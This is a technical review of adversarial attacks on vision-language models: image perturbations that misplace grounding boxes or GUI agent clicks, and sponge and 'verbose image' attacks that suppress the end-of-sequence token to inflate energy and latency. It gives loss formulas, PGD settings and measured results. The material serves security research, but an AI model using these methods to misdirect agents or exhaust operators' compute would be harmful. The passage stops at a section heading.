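# Attacks on visual grounding and on inference cost in large vision-language models, and the robustness measured against them

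## How vision-language models locate objects and what their answers cost

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as input along with text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about documents, and perform visual grounding, in which the model finds the place in an image that a piece of text describes and returns it as a box or a point. The text may be a referring expression, which is a phrase that picks out one object, such as "the man in the red hat". In graphical user interface (GUI) grounding, the text is an instruction about a screenshot, and the model returns the point where a software agent will click.

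The location a VLM gives and the length of its answer both depend on the image's pixels. Anyone who can alter the image can therefore move the box to the wrong object or the click to the wrong button. They can also make the answer longer, which uses more of the operator's time and electricity. Both weaknesses come from the way a VLM turns an image into a string of tokens.

### From pixels to an answer

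Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe how vision-language models usually process an image in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A connector, often a single linear layer or a very small network, converts the embeddings into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, such as a word, a piece of a word or a single digit. The language model then receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's request as one sequence.

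Models differ in how many visual tokens they produce per image. InternVL3 resizes every image to 490 × 490 pixels and cuts it into 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 embeddings. It then compresses these to 265 tokens, whatever the size of the original. Qwen2-VL works near the image's native resolution, so it produces 73 tokens for a 224 × 224 image and 1,033 for an 896 × 896 one.

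From this sequence the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the answer. Under greedy decoding, the simplest rule, the software takes the most probable one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model generates the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, or when the answer reaches the output limit, the largest number of tokens that the operator allows. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_T is the product of the steps:

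p(y₁ … y_T | image, text) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, image, text)

The last factor in that product is the probability of the EOS token, which the model computes in the same way as the others. The answer has no preset length, only the maximum set by the limit.

### Boxes and clicks written as text

Older detectors predict boxes with a dedicated output layer for geometry, whereas most VLMs that do grounding write the coordinates as text. Ran and Zhao (2026) describe this process in *MissClick* for two GUI grounding models, OS-Atlas and UGround, using coordinates that run from 0 to 1,000 across both the width and the height of the screen. Suppose a checkout button fills the box (920, 700, 980, 760), given as left, top, right and bottom edge. OS-Atlas writes these four numbers, and the surrounding software clicks on the centre, (950, 730). UGround writes the point itself. In both models each digit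 is a separate token, so 950 consists of the tokens 9, 5 and 0, with place values 100, 10 and 1.

One wrong token can move UGround's click a long way or hardly at all. If the correct horizontal coordinate is 950 and the model generates 8 in place of 9, the click lands at 850, a tenth of the screen's width to the left and well outside the button. If it generates 1 in place of the final 0, the click lands at 951, which makes no practical difference.

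Other models have special location tokens in their vocabulary. In the simplest version, each of 1,000 coordinate values has its own token. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-Token*, point out that the tokens for 323 and 324 are then unrelated, although the positions are adjacent. They instead use a separate token for each combination of axis, decimal place and digit, 60 in all, and write a box as twelve of these tokens. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Everything in Tokens for Multimodal Large Language Models*, lay a grid over the picture, with one token per cell, and add offset tokens that shift a first guess to a nearby position. The format matters to an attacker because it determines which token probabilities have to change. One wrong location token can move the edge of a box across the picture, whereas with ordinary digits a large shift depends mostly on changing the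 hundreds digit.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on what in the image determines the box a model predicts. The experiment copied visual tokens at random from inside an object into the area around it, so that an eye might end up below a mouth, and then checked whether the predicted box grew. Localisation depended mainly on whether a region contained object-related tokens, and much less on whether those tokens formed a coherent object. This suggests, but does not prove, that an attacker can shift a box without adding anything a person would recognise as an object.

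Researchers score a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box is (0, 0, 10, 10) and the prediction is (5, 0, 15, 10), they share a strip 5 wide and 10 high, so the intersection is 50. The union is 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, and the IoU is 1/3. The usual measure, IoU@0.5, is the share of predictions whose IoU exceeds 0.5, so this prediction counts as wrong. In this example, a prediction shifted sideways from the correct box by a distance d has an IoU of (10 − d)/(10 + d), which falls to 0.5 when d is a third of the box's width.

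So a box can be fairly inaccurate and still count as correct at the 0.5 threshold. Zhu and colleagues' best model places 93.1% of its boxes correctly at 0.5 on RefCOCO, a standard set of referring expressions, but only 33.4% at the strict threshold of 0.95. An attack that pushes a box below 0.5 has therefore caused more than a small error in its edges. Clicks need no such threshold, since a click is correct if it falls inside the right button or field.

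### What one more token costs

The language model runs in two phases with very different computational demands. In the first, prefill, it processes all the input tokens in a single parallel pass. For each token it computes vectors called keys and values, which the attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens, and the software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Without the cache, the model would have to repeat this computation over the whole sequence for every new token.

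The second phase, decoding, generates the answer, with one pass through the model for each token. Every pass reads all the model's weights from memory to produce a single token, which then joins the cache. Decoding therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory, whereas prefill keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy. Each pass also takes slightly more work as the cache grows. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on speed by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes the work per pass with a KV cache as close to linear in the length of the context. The number of passes has a larger effect on the total work than this growth does.

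In July 2026 Zhan and colleagues published measurements of these costs in VLMs on small devices. They ran five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, from three families, at four image resolutions. Their hardware was a laptop graphics processor (an RTX 3070 with its clock locked) and a Jetson Orin NX, an embedded board of the kind found in robots. All models used greedy decoding and handled one request at a time. On the laptop they fitted a straight line to the running time,

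t ≈ a · (input tokens) + b · (output tokens) + c,

and obtained these values:

| Model | a: ms per input token | b: ms per output token | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 0.28 | 3.14 | 11 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.30 | 5.25 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.14 | 5.46 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.67 | 8.18 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 12.46 | 17 |

For InternVL3-1B, the fixed overhead c is 178 ms. With 300 input tokens, the formula gives about 1.5 seconds for a 400-token answer and 12.8 seconds for a 4,000-token answer, if the relationship is still linear at that length.

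Energy is average power multiplied by time. Within each model, average power varied by less than 5% across resolutions, image contents and prompts, so almost all the differences in energy came from running time. The clearest example comes from running the same images with two prompts on the Jetson board. InternVL3-1B generated 398 tokens on average and used 291 joules with a prompt to describe the image, compared with 3 tokens and 28 joules with a prompt for the main object in one word. Prefill took 1.8 seconds with either prompt, while decoding took 18 seconds for the description and 0.07 seconds for the one-word answer.

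The content of an image alone can also change how much energy a request uses. At a fixed resolution, InternVL3-1B used between 104 and 428 joules per request on ordinary photographs that no attacker had altered, because it wrote longer descriptions of crowded scenes.

In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of output length more strictly by keeping the prompt and image fixed. They switched off the normal stopping rule, forced Qwen2-VL-2B to generate exactly 1, 8, 16 and so on up to 256 tokens, and metered the power supplied to the whole computer. Energy use rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens. Each output token used 384 to 404 millijoules on a Raspberry Pi 5 with an accelerator chip, and 556 to 583 on a Jetson Orin Nano. The fixed energy of adding an image equalled that of only about 2 to 12 output tokens, depending on resolution.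 *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found the same linear pattern in text-only models (R² = 0.999).

Processing an image can use a large share of the energy, so "seeing is free" is too strong as a general rule. In Zhan and colleagues' laptop runs at 448 × 448 pixels, decoding took 86 to 97% of the energy. But when Qwen2.5-VL-3B processed 896 × 896 images on the Jetson, decoding's share fell to 46%, because prefill over more than a thousand visual tokens took 18.7 seconds and the answers averaged only 109 tokens. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which covers text models in software development, reports a similar exception. Decoding dominated in four of its five scenarios, and the fifth had an input far longer than its output. With a large image and a short answer, most of the energy goes to processing the input. A longer answer quickly shifts the balance towards decoding,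 since a thousand output tokens would take about 145 seconds at the Jetson's rate in this example.

The constant power may not carry over to other hardware either. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill draws high power for a short time and decoding draws lower power for longer. Zhan and colleagues compared their two prompts only on the Jetson, in a mode capped at 15 watts, where InternVL3-1B drew 14.6 to 14.8 watts. The cap may explain part of why the power stayed constant. They also measured single requests, whereas a cloud service processes many together. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that the cached material and the energy used in decoding grow with the number of requests in a batch as well as with the length of the context. Joules per token measured on a Raspberry Pi are a poor basis for estimating a data centre's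 electricity bill. The dependence on the number of decoding steps is much more likely to hold on other hardware, since it follows from generating one token at a time.

### Computing a harmful image

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes and applies to the input to make the model fail. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any colour value in a pixel may change, on a scale from 0 to 255. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a budget of 16, so each colour value may rise or fall by about 6% of its range.

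Most of the attacks find the perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD). Training a network means computing how the error changes with each weight and adjusting the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and computes how some objective L changes with each pixel. Ran and Zhao write one step as

δ ← Π( δ ± α · sign(∇L) ).

Here δ is the perturbation, ∇L the gradient of the objective with respect to δ, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down. The attacker adds the step to increase L and subtracts it to decrease L. The projection Π then clips each value to the range from −ε to ε, and the finished pixels must also remain valid colours. Gao and colleagues take 100 steps of size 1. A pixel that always moves the same way reaches the end of that range after 16 steps, which leaves plenty for corrections.

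The method comes from research on image classifiers, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treated robust training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that most increases the model's loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

Gradients cannot pass through a VLM's choice of the most probable token, because that choice is discrete. The attacker therefore feeds the model a prepared answer, such as the correct coordinates, and computes the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens given the preceding ones. These probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels. At test time, however, the model generates its own answer, so an attack can do well on its objective and still fail to change the output.

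All of this needs white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the service returns. According to Gu and colleagues, such an attacker can compute the image on another model and hope that it also works on the target, or send queries to the target and learn from the responses, in some cases from the response time alone.

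An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. For boxes, Gao and colleagues use the same sum of token log-probabilities for both, minimising it for the correct box or maximising it for a box the attacker has picked. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet a paper's own criterion, depends heavily on whether the attack is targeted. In Ran and Zhao's evaluation, an answer with no readable coordinates counts as a success for the untargeted attack and a failure for the targeted one.

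An attack that moves the model's box or click is an attack on integrity, while one that makes the answer slow or expensive is an attack on availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses both terms in its classification of attacks on AI. In a presentation that NIST published, Vassilev describes integrity attacks as causing incorrect output and availability attacks as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. Availability attacks of this kind are also called energy-latency attacks. Unlike a flood of network traffic, they need only one request of normal size to cause the extra work. Gu and colleagues add that such an attack may leave the answer correct, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy will miss it.

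The common measure of an availability attack is the amplification factor, which is the resource use or output length under attack divided by the same quantity for the clean input. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, going from the one-word prompt to the description multiplied the number of tokens by about 130 but the energy by only about 10, because both requests required the same prefill. Measuring the factor in tokens can therefore make an attack look far more severe than measuring it in joules, especially when the clean answer is very short.

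An attacker can move a click or prolong an answer by altering the input image. Both attacks use gradients computed from the token probabilities back through the language model and the connector to the pixels. Moving a click requires changing the probabilities of a few digits, while prolonging an answer requires lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token at every position where the model might stop. If the software samples tokens and EOS has probability q at each step, the expected length is 1/q tokens, or 100 tokens for q = 0.01 and 1,000 for q = 0.001. Under greedy decoding, the answer continues as long as some other token is more probable than EOS. Kuofeng Gao was the first author of early papers on both kinds of attack in 2024, one on images that move the predicted box and one on "verbose images" that prolong the answer.

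## Slowing neural networks before vision-language models (2021–2022)

Early research on adversarial inputs was mostly about inputs that cause wrong answers. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead searched for inputs that make a network use a lot of time and energy, which they called sponge examples. They observed that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of each. The paper first appeared in June 2020, but this report uses the revised version of May 2021. All its measurements, and those of the two attacks that followed in 2022, come from models and hardware that are now old.

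### Two ways to make an input expensive

One way to make a network use more energy is to reduce the number of zeros inside it. Many networks pass their intermediate values through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, x) and so turns negative values into zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero and compressing zeros in memory. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving. Ordinary graphics processors gain little from these zeros because, as Gu and colleagues note, their standard routines generally do not skip them.

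The other way is to increase the number of tokens. Text models split unfamiliar words into smaller tokens from their vocabulary. In Shumailov and colleagues' example, "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, the same word with one typing error becomes seven, and a string of 16 characters that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16. The model has more to process even though the input has no more characters. In a translation model, an odd input can also produce a much longer output, which requires more passes through the decoder, the part of the model that generates the translation.

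Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find inputs that make a network use more energy or time. It starts with a pool of random sentences or images and scores each by the energy or time the network uses to process it. The top 10% become parents. For text, the algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, and for images it mixes the pixels of two parents through a random mask. It then changes some words or pixels at random and scores the new pool. An attacker who knows the weights can estimate the energy from the number of operations, and one who doesn't can measure the response time, so the method also works on a remote service.

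For images they also tried a gradient method, L-BFGS, which minimised

−Σₗ ‖aₗ‖₂,

where aₗ is the vector of activations (intermediate values) in layer l. Minimising this quantity makes the activations large throughout the network, which leaves fewer zeros. They did not use it on text, because words are discrete and the gradient cannot pass through them.

### Large effects on text, small ones on images

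The increase in energy use varied widely across language models. On one English-to-German translation model, a 15-character sponge example used 31 times as much GPU energy as natural text of the same length and took 26 times as long to process. On an English-to-French model, energy use rose only by a factor of 4.3. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, which requires the model to return a label and generate no text, a 15-character sponge example raised energy use by 11%.

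On a language-understanding task with 50-character inputs, processing random strings took 13.5 times as much energy as processing natural text, and sponge examples took 26.6 times as much. Random characters split into many tokens, so an attacker could raise energy use considerably without searching for sponge examples.

The optimised examples were much less effective on other models. Sponge examples computed for one translation model raised its energy use on a graphics processor by a factor of 41, but raised that of three other translation models by factors of only 1.8 to 2.8. The attack was much more effective when the attacker could query the target. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, the genetic algorithm found 50-character inputs that took up to 6 seconds to translate, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for natural text. This factor of 6,000 compares the slowest example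 with an average, and it covers only time because the researchers could not see how much energy Azure used. Azure returned translations thousands of characters long, so longer output explains at least part of the delay. The experiments took around 200,000 queries, and the researchers reported the problem to Microsoft.

On image classifiers, sponge examples raised energy use by only 1 to 3%. This increase was estimated on a simulated chip that saves energy when values are zero, because the differences were too small to measure reliably on a real graphics processor. These classifiers resize every image to a fixed size and return one label, so an attack cannot lengthen the input or output and can only reduce the number of zeros. With ordinary images, running ResNet-18, a common classifier, on the simulated chip took 87% of the energy it would have taken without the chip's optimisations. An attack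 that cancelled the whole saving could have added about 15%, but the gradient method added only 3%.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later found simpler image attacks that had a similar effect and took a fraction of the time to compute, but there was still a limit on how much computation they could force. Attacks can also target networks that stop early on easy images, but there too the limit is usually close to the computation needed to run the whole network. The limit is much higher for a model that writes text, where it is set by the maximum output length.

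### Delaying the end of a translation

Shumailov and colleagues' genetic algorithm scored whole inputs by how much energy or time the model used to process them, and did not directly target the EOS token. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) targeted it in machine translation. They looked for one to three small changes to a normal sentence that would keep the model generating text.

Their attack computes

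f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ(EOS) + pᵢ(oᵢ)),

where n is the length of the current translation, oᵢ is the token the model chose at position i, and pᵢ gives the probabilities there. The attacker wants f to be small. The first term makes stopping less likely. The second makes the chosen tokens less likely, because the probability of EOS depends on what the model has already written, and a different translation may not end at the same place.

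The attack uses the gradient of f with respect to each input token to find the word that most affects f. It then generates variants of that word by inserting a letter or digit at any position, substituting another token, or choosing a replacement that preserves the sentence's grammatical structure. For example, "understand" in "If you understand this one, then the others are nearly the same" can become "undaerstand", "share" or "know". Finally, the attack runs the candidates through the translator and keeps the one that produces the longest output.

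Chen and colleagues tested three public translators on 1,000 sentences each. These are the average increases in response time after a single change:

| Translator (output limit) | Processor | One character inserted | One token replaced | One structure-preserving replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP (512) | CPU | 765% | 3,154% | 147% |
| | GPU | 462% | 1,954% | 101% |
| AllenAI (200) | CPU | 27% | 49% | 86% |
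| | GPU | 22% | 31% | 70% |
| T5 (200) | CPU | 191% | 352% | 86% |
| | GPU | 165% | 305% | 76% |

The paper's headline figures are increases in response time of 85% to 3,153% on the CPU, where the maximum means translation took more than 32 times as long, and 76% to 1,953% on the GPU. These ranges leave out the weaker results for AllenAI's model, where inserting one character increased response time by only about a quarter. The translator with the highest output limit had the largest increases, which makes sense because it can produce the longest output. The limit does not explain why T5 was so much easier to slow down than AllenAI's model, since both stopped at 200 tokens.

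Four existing methods for provoking wrong translations had little effect on output length. With one change to the input sentence, the largest average increase in decoder passes was 19%, and some methods made the output shorter. Tests of a translator's correctness therefore don't measure how long an altered sentence might keep it running.

The same paper includes a survey of output limits in 1,455 translation models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. Of these, 1,370 (94%) had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens, or 97.86% of the 1,400 whose configuration files stated a limit. None of the files set a maximum running time. The limits were meant to stop a model that never finished, and ordinary sentences rarely came near them.

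Chen and colleagues argue that a small output limit is impractical because translations vary so much in length. In a large collection of United Nations documents, a limit of 42 would cut off half of the Russian translations from Chinese. This is a good argument against a limit of 42, but a weaker one against a limit of 512, since the longest translation listed for that language pair had a length of 180. Whether output limits work as a defence for VLMs, whose answers are much less predictable in length, is a question for later work.

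Feng, Han and colleagues' extended version, *LLMEffiChecker*, which includes download figures from late 2023 and early 2024, also covers other text generators. In one example, adding a single character increased the running time of CodeGen, a model that writes program code, from 0.58 to 9.13 seconds. CodeGen has no separate network for reading the input, which makes it more like the language models in today's VLMs than the 2022 translators were.

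### The first attack of this kind through an image

An image captioning model writes a sentence, whereas a classifier returns one label, so the number of tokens it generates can grow. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) showed that changes to an image's pixels can control this number. The paper appeared in March, some months before the translation attack, and several of the same researchers worked on both. They describe it as the first test of captioning models' efficiency under attack.

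The attack works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Write lᵢ(k) for the logit of token k at position i. The objective has two parts:

L_EOS = (1/n) Σᵢ [ lᵢ(EOS) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) lᵢ(k) ]

L_dep = (1/n) Σᵢ [ lᵢ(oᵢ) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) lᵢ(k) ]

The attacker minimises L_EOS + λ·L_dep, where λ weights the second term. L_EOS is the score of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token compared with the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. With those weights held fixed, its gradient equals that of the average log-probability of EOS, so lowering L_EOS delays the end of the caption. L_dep applies the same penalty to the tokens the model currently outputs. This second term is included because EOS is unlikely in a typical caption except at the last position, where the model is likely to stop if the preceding words stay the same but may continue if they change.

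Chen and colleagues limited the pixel changes with one of two budgets, using pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The first limited the change to any single value to 0.03, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The second limited the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, to 40. They added a penalty for exceeding the budget, whereas PGD clips the image back into it. A penalty does not guarantee that the image stays within the budget, and the maximum change averaged 0.04 under the first one. Under the second, the L2 norm averaged 4.64, far below the limit.

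The four attacked models were small by present standards. Each combined an image network with a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. Two were trained on Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 captioned photographs, and two on the larger MS-COCO. All had an output limit of 60 tokens because the longest caption in the training data had 53.

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract an increase in latency of "up to 483.86%", but their results show that this is the increase in decoder passes. Response time rose by at most 203% on the CPU and about 300% on the GPU across all the settings they tried. One would expect such a gap, because the time needed to process the image is fixed. In the weakest case on the CPU, 271% more decoder passes added only 8% to the response time.

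The 483.86% figure also seems to reflect the output limit more than the strength of the attack. It was identical at three settings of λ, which suggests that all the captions had reached the 60-token limit. If so, the clean captions averaged about 10 tokens, and no attack could have done better against that model without a higher limit.

### Long answers and accuracy scores

The long captions were poor, with BLEU scores 69 to 100% lower in tests by Chen and colleagues. BLEU measures how much a generated text overlaps with reference texts written by people. Anyone with reference captions would have noticed the attack at once, but a deployed service has none for the images its users send, and a test on clean images would show nothing wrong.

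A model's confidence is not much help in detecting sponge examples either. Azure's translator gave its translations of them confidence scores above 0.9. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on networks whose units communicate by pulses, describes the original sponge examples as preserving the predicted class, but Shumailov and colleagues' objectives rewarded only inference cost and did not require the prediction to stay the same. Later attackers can add that requirement to their objectives, but the early examples should not be assumed to meet it.

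Tampering with training produced the clearest case of high cost with normal accuracy. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker control over a few of a model's training updates, as might happen when a company outsources training. The resulting model used more energy on every input, and the attack could cancel almost all the savings of a specialised chip. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), the loss of accuracy was too small to notice. The extra energy use came from fewer zero activations, which need not affect the answer. An attack that lengthens the answer does change the text, but the first part may still be correct, and a benchmark that scores only a label or a short phrase may miss the rest.

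VLMs have the same weakness as the captioning models, but their output can be much longer. By late 2023, Feng and colleagues' list of widely downloaded language models included some with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, compared with 60 for the captioning models. In 2024, the "verbose images" attack applied the idea of delaying EOS to VLMs.

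## Images that delay the end of an answer (2024)

A barely visible change to a photograph can make a VLM write hundreds of tokens instead of a short caption. Gao, Bai and colleagues demonstrated this on four models in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (ICLR 2024). They called the altered pictures verbose images. A follow-up in April 2024 extended the method to video.

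Gao and colleagues found that energy use and response time both rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens in the answer, a pattern that Zhan and colleagues later found on small devices. The attack therefore aims for a longer answer. PGD can't optimize the length N directly because N is a whole number and provides no gradient, so Gao and colleagues replaced it with three losses that vary smoothly with the pixels and tend to go with long answers. Computing these losses requires white-box access.

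### Three substitutes for length

Write fᵢ(x′) for the probabilities that the model assigns to all the tokens in its vocabulary at position i of the answer, given the altered image x′. The delayed EOS loss is the average probability of the EOS token over the N positions:

L₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ^EOS(x′)

It covers every position because the models in these tests choose tokens partly at random, so the attacker cannot know where a given answer will stop.

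Like NICGSlowDown, the captioning attack of 2022, the method also tries to change the words that precede EOS. NICGSlowDown did this by lowering the scores of the particular tokens in the current caption. Gao and colleagues argue that this suits VLMs poorly, since a model that samples its words may write a different caption on the next run. Their uncertainty loss flattens the whole distribution at each position instead:

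L₂ = Σᵢ D_KL(fᵢ(x′), U)

Here U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the divergence from U equals log V minus the entropy of fᵢ, so minimising L₂ maximises that entropy and spreads probability as evenly as possible across the vocabulary. This can also make the model less likely to stop. If EOS has a probability of 0.95 after a finished caption, flattening the distribution there removes most of that probability. A fully uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens would leave EOS with 1/32,000.

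The token diversity loss acts on hidden states, the vectors that the model computes internally for each token it generates. Stacking the vectors g₁ … g_N gives a matrix, and the rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions among them. Gao and colleagues try to raise the rank, on the theory that varied hidden states keep the model from settling on a coherent text. Optimising the rank directly is computationally intractable, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values:

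L₃ = −‖[g₁(x′); g₂(x′); … ; g_N(x′)]‖_*

Two tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 0) give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2. The norm is an imperfect measure of diversity because it also grows when the vectors get longer. For example, (2, 0) and (2, 0) give 2.83, even though the two vectors are identical.

### Weights that change during the attack

PGD minimises the sum λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃. The losses differ greatly in size, since L₁ is an average probability and cannot exceed 1, while L₂ adds up over all the tokens and can run into the thousands. Gao and colleagues therefore recompute the weights at every step t:

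λₖ(t) = |L₂| / |Lₖ| / Tₖ(t), with Tₖ(t) = aₖ ln t + bₖ

The formula uses the losses from the previous step. The ratio |L₂|/|Lₖ| scales each term to the size of L₂. It also maintains a strong incentive to lower the EOS probability once that probability is small, because lowering L₁ from 0.01 to 0.001 then reduces the weighted loss about as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01.

Tₖ reduces a term's weight as the attack goes on, and does so faster for the EOS loss than for the diversity loss. For the EOS loss, a₁ = 10 and b₁ = −20, so T₁ rises from 0.8 at step 8 to 10 at step 20 and 49 at step 1,000. For the diversity loss, a₃ = 0.5 and b₃ = 1, so T₃ rises only from 1 to 4.5 over the whole run. Momentum then smooths the changes by setting each new weight to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the value from the formula.

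The software cannot follow these printed settings exactly. T₁ is negative for the first seven steps, which would make the attack raise the probability of EOS. Setting a₂ = b₂ = 0 also makes T₂ zero, so computing λ₂ would require dividing by zero.

### Results on four models

The targets were BLIP, a captioning model with 224 million parameters; BLIP-2, with a language model of 2.7 billion; and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which both use the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. Each model described 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The perturbation budget was 8, the number of PGD steps 1,000 and the output limit 512 tokens. The models used nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. These are the averages over three runs on an A100 graphics processor,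 from clean to verbose images:

| Model | Images | Tokens | Factor | Response time (s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | MS-COCO | 10 → 319 | 31.8 | 0.21 → 5.13 | 10 → 407 |
| | ImageNet | 10 → 268 | 26.4 | 0.22 → 4.31 | 9 → 345 |
| BLIP-2 | MS-COCO | 9 → 227 | 25.7 | 0.39 → 7.97 | 16 → 322 |
| | ImageNet | 8 → 251 | 30.9 | 0.37 → 10.26 | 15 → 399 |
| InstructBLIP | MS-COCO | 64 → 140 | 2.2 | 2.97 → 6.15 | 152 → 316 |
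| | ImageNet | 54 → 132 | 2.4 | 2.60 → 6.05 | 128 → 300 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MS-COCO | 45 → 321 | 7.1 | 10.39 → 67.14 | 330 → 2,113 |
| | ImageNet | 41 → 321 | 7.8 | 9.11 → 64.31 | 295 → 2,025 |

Random noise within the same budget left the lengths almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues also ran two older attacks with the same budget and number of steps. NICGSlowDown produced 179, 104, 94 and 233 tokens on MS-COCO, in the order of the table. Images optimised to enlarge the network's activations, following Shumailov and colleagues, produced 66, 23, 93 and 220. Since that objective does not include length, the 220 tokens from MiniGPT-4 suggest that this model is easily pushed into long answers.

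The margin over NICGSlowDown depends on how the model picks its tokens. On BLIP-2 with MS-COCO, verbose images produced 2.2 times as many tokens as NICGSlowDown under nucleus sampling, 1.7 times as many under greedy decoding, and 1.4 times as many under beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and has no randomness. The claim that NICGSlowDown suffers from random sampling fits these three results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the factor was also 1.4 under top-k sampling, which picks at random from the ten most probable tokens.

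Smaller perturbations also lengthened the output. With a perturbation budget of 2, BLIP-2 generated 92 tokens per MS-COCO image, ten times its output length on clean images. Raising the budget to 32 increased the output to 287 tokens, but it also raised a standard measure of perceptual difference from 0.004 to 0.16.

### How short captions inflate the ratio

The paper's headline figures for output length under attack are 7.87 times the clean length on MS-COCO and 8.56 times on ImageNet. Each is the sum of the four models' average lengths under attack divided by the sum of their clean averages, which on MS-COCO is 1,007 tokens divided by 128. This is more cautious than averaging the four models' separate factors, which would give 16.7. Without BLIP and BLIP-2, whose clean captions have only about ten tokens, the combined factor falls to 4.2 on MS-COCO and 4.8 on ImageNet.

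The factor by which an attack lengthens answers depends partly on how long the model's clean answers are. BLIP and MiniGPT-4 both wrote about 320 tokens per verbose image from MS-COCO, but this was 32 times the clean length for BLIP and 7 times for MiniGPT-4. The attack closed 61% of the gap between the clean length and the output limit for BLIP, 59% for MiniGPT-4 and 17% for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP was therefore harder to attack, and its low factor is not just a result of longer clean answers. Although BLIP had a higher factor than MiniGPT-4, the attack wasted more energy on MiniGPT-4, about 1,780 joules per image compared with about 400 for BLIP.

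The relative increase is even larger on tasks that normally produce shorter answers. When BLIP-2 answered questions about images, its answers averaged about six tokens on clean images and 272 and 280 tokens under attack on the two question sets, or 42 and 49 times as long. The attacked answers were only slightly longer than the attacked captions on ImageNet.

The output limit also affects caption length. With limits of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, BLIP-2's captions for verbose images from MS-COCO averaged 62, 109, 227 and 418 tokens, always between 41% and 48% of the limit. Clean captions stayed at about eight tokens. The measured increase therefore ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 51, depending on the limit the operator chooses.

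Such proportional growth would be expected if some images produced answers that ran to the limit and the rest failed. The distribution of answer lengths supports this, with one peak for short answers and another for long ones. Gao and colleagues found that when answers were short, BLIP and BLIP-2 had often written a caption of normal length, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 had tended to return an apology for being unable to describe the image. The average of 227 tokens is therefore a poor guide to the length of the answer for any one image.

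The wording of a request can lengthen an answer as much as the attack does. In an example from the same paper, MiniGPT-4 wrote 10 tokens about a photograph when asked for one sentence, 223 when asked for details and 552 when asked for a very detailed analysis. Its average under attack was 321. If a service's users routinely ask for detailed descriptions, an attack of this strength would lengthen answers little or not at all. Gao and colleagues use the example to argue that a low output limit would cut off legitimate answers, but it also shows how much their ratios depend on using a brief caption as the baseline.

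All four models are now old. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran the method on three models from 2025 in *LingoLoop Attack*, and answers to MS-COCO images grew to between 3.9 and 5.9 times their clean length. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) confined the changes to 5% of the image and measured smaller increases, of 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 60% on InternVL3-8B.

### What the long answers contain

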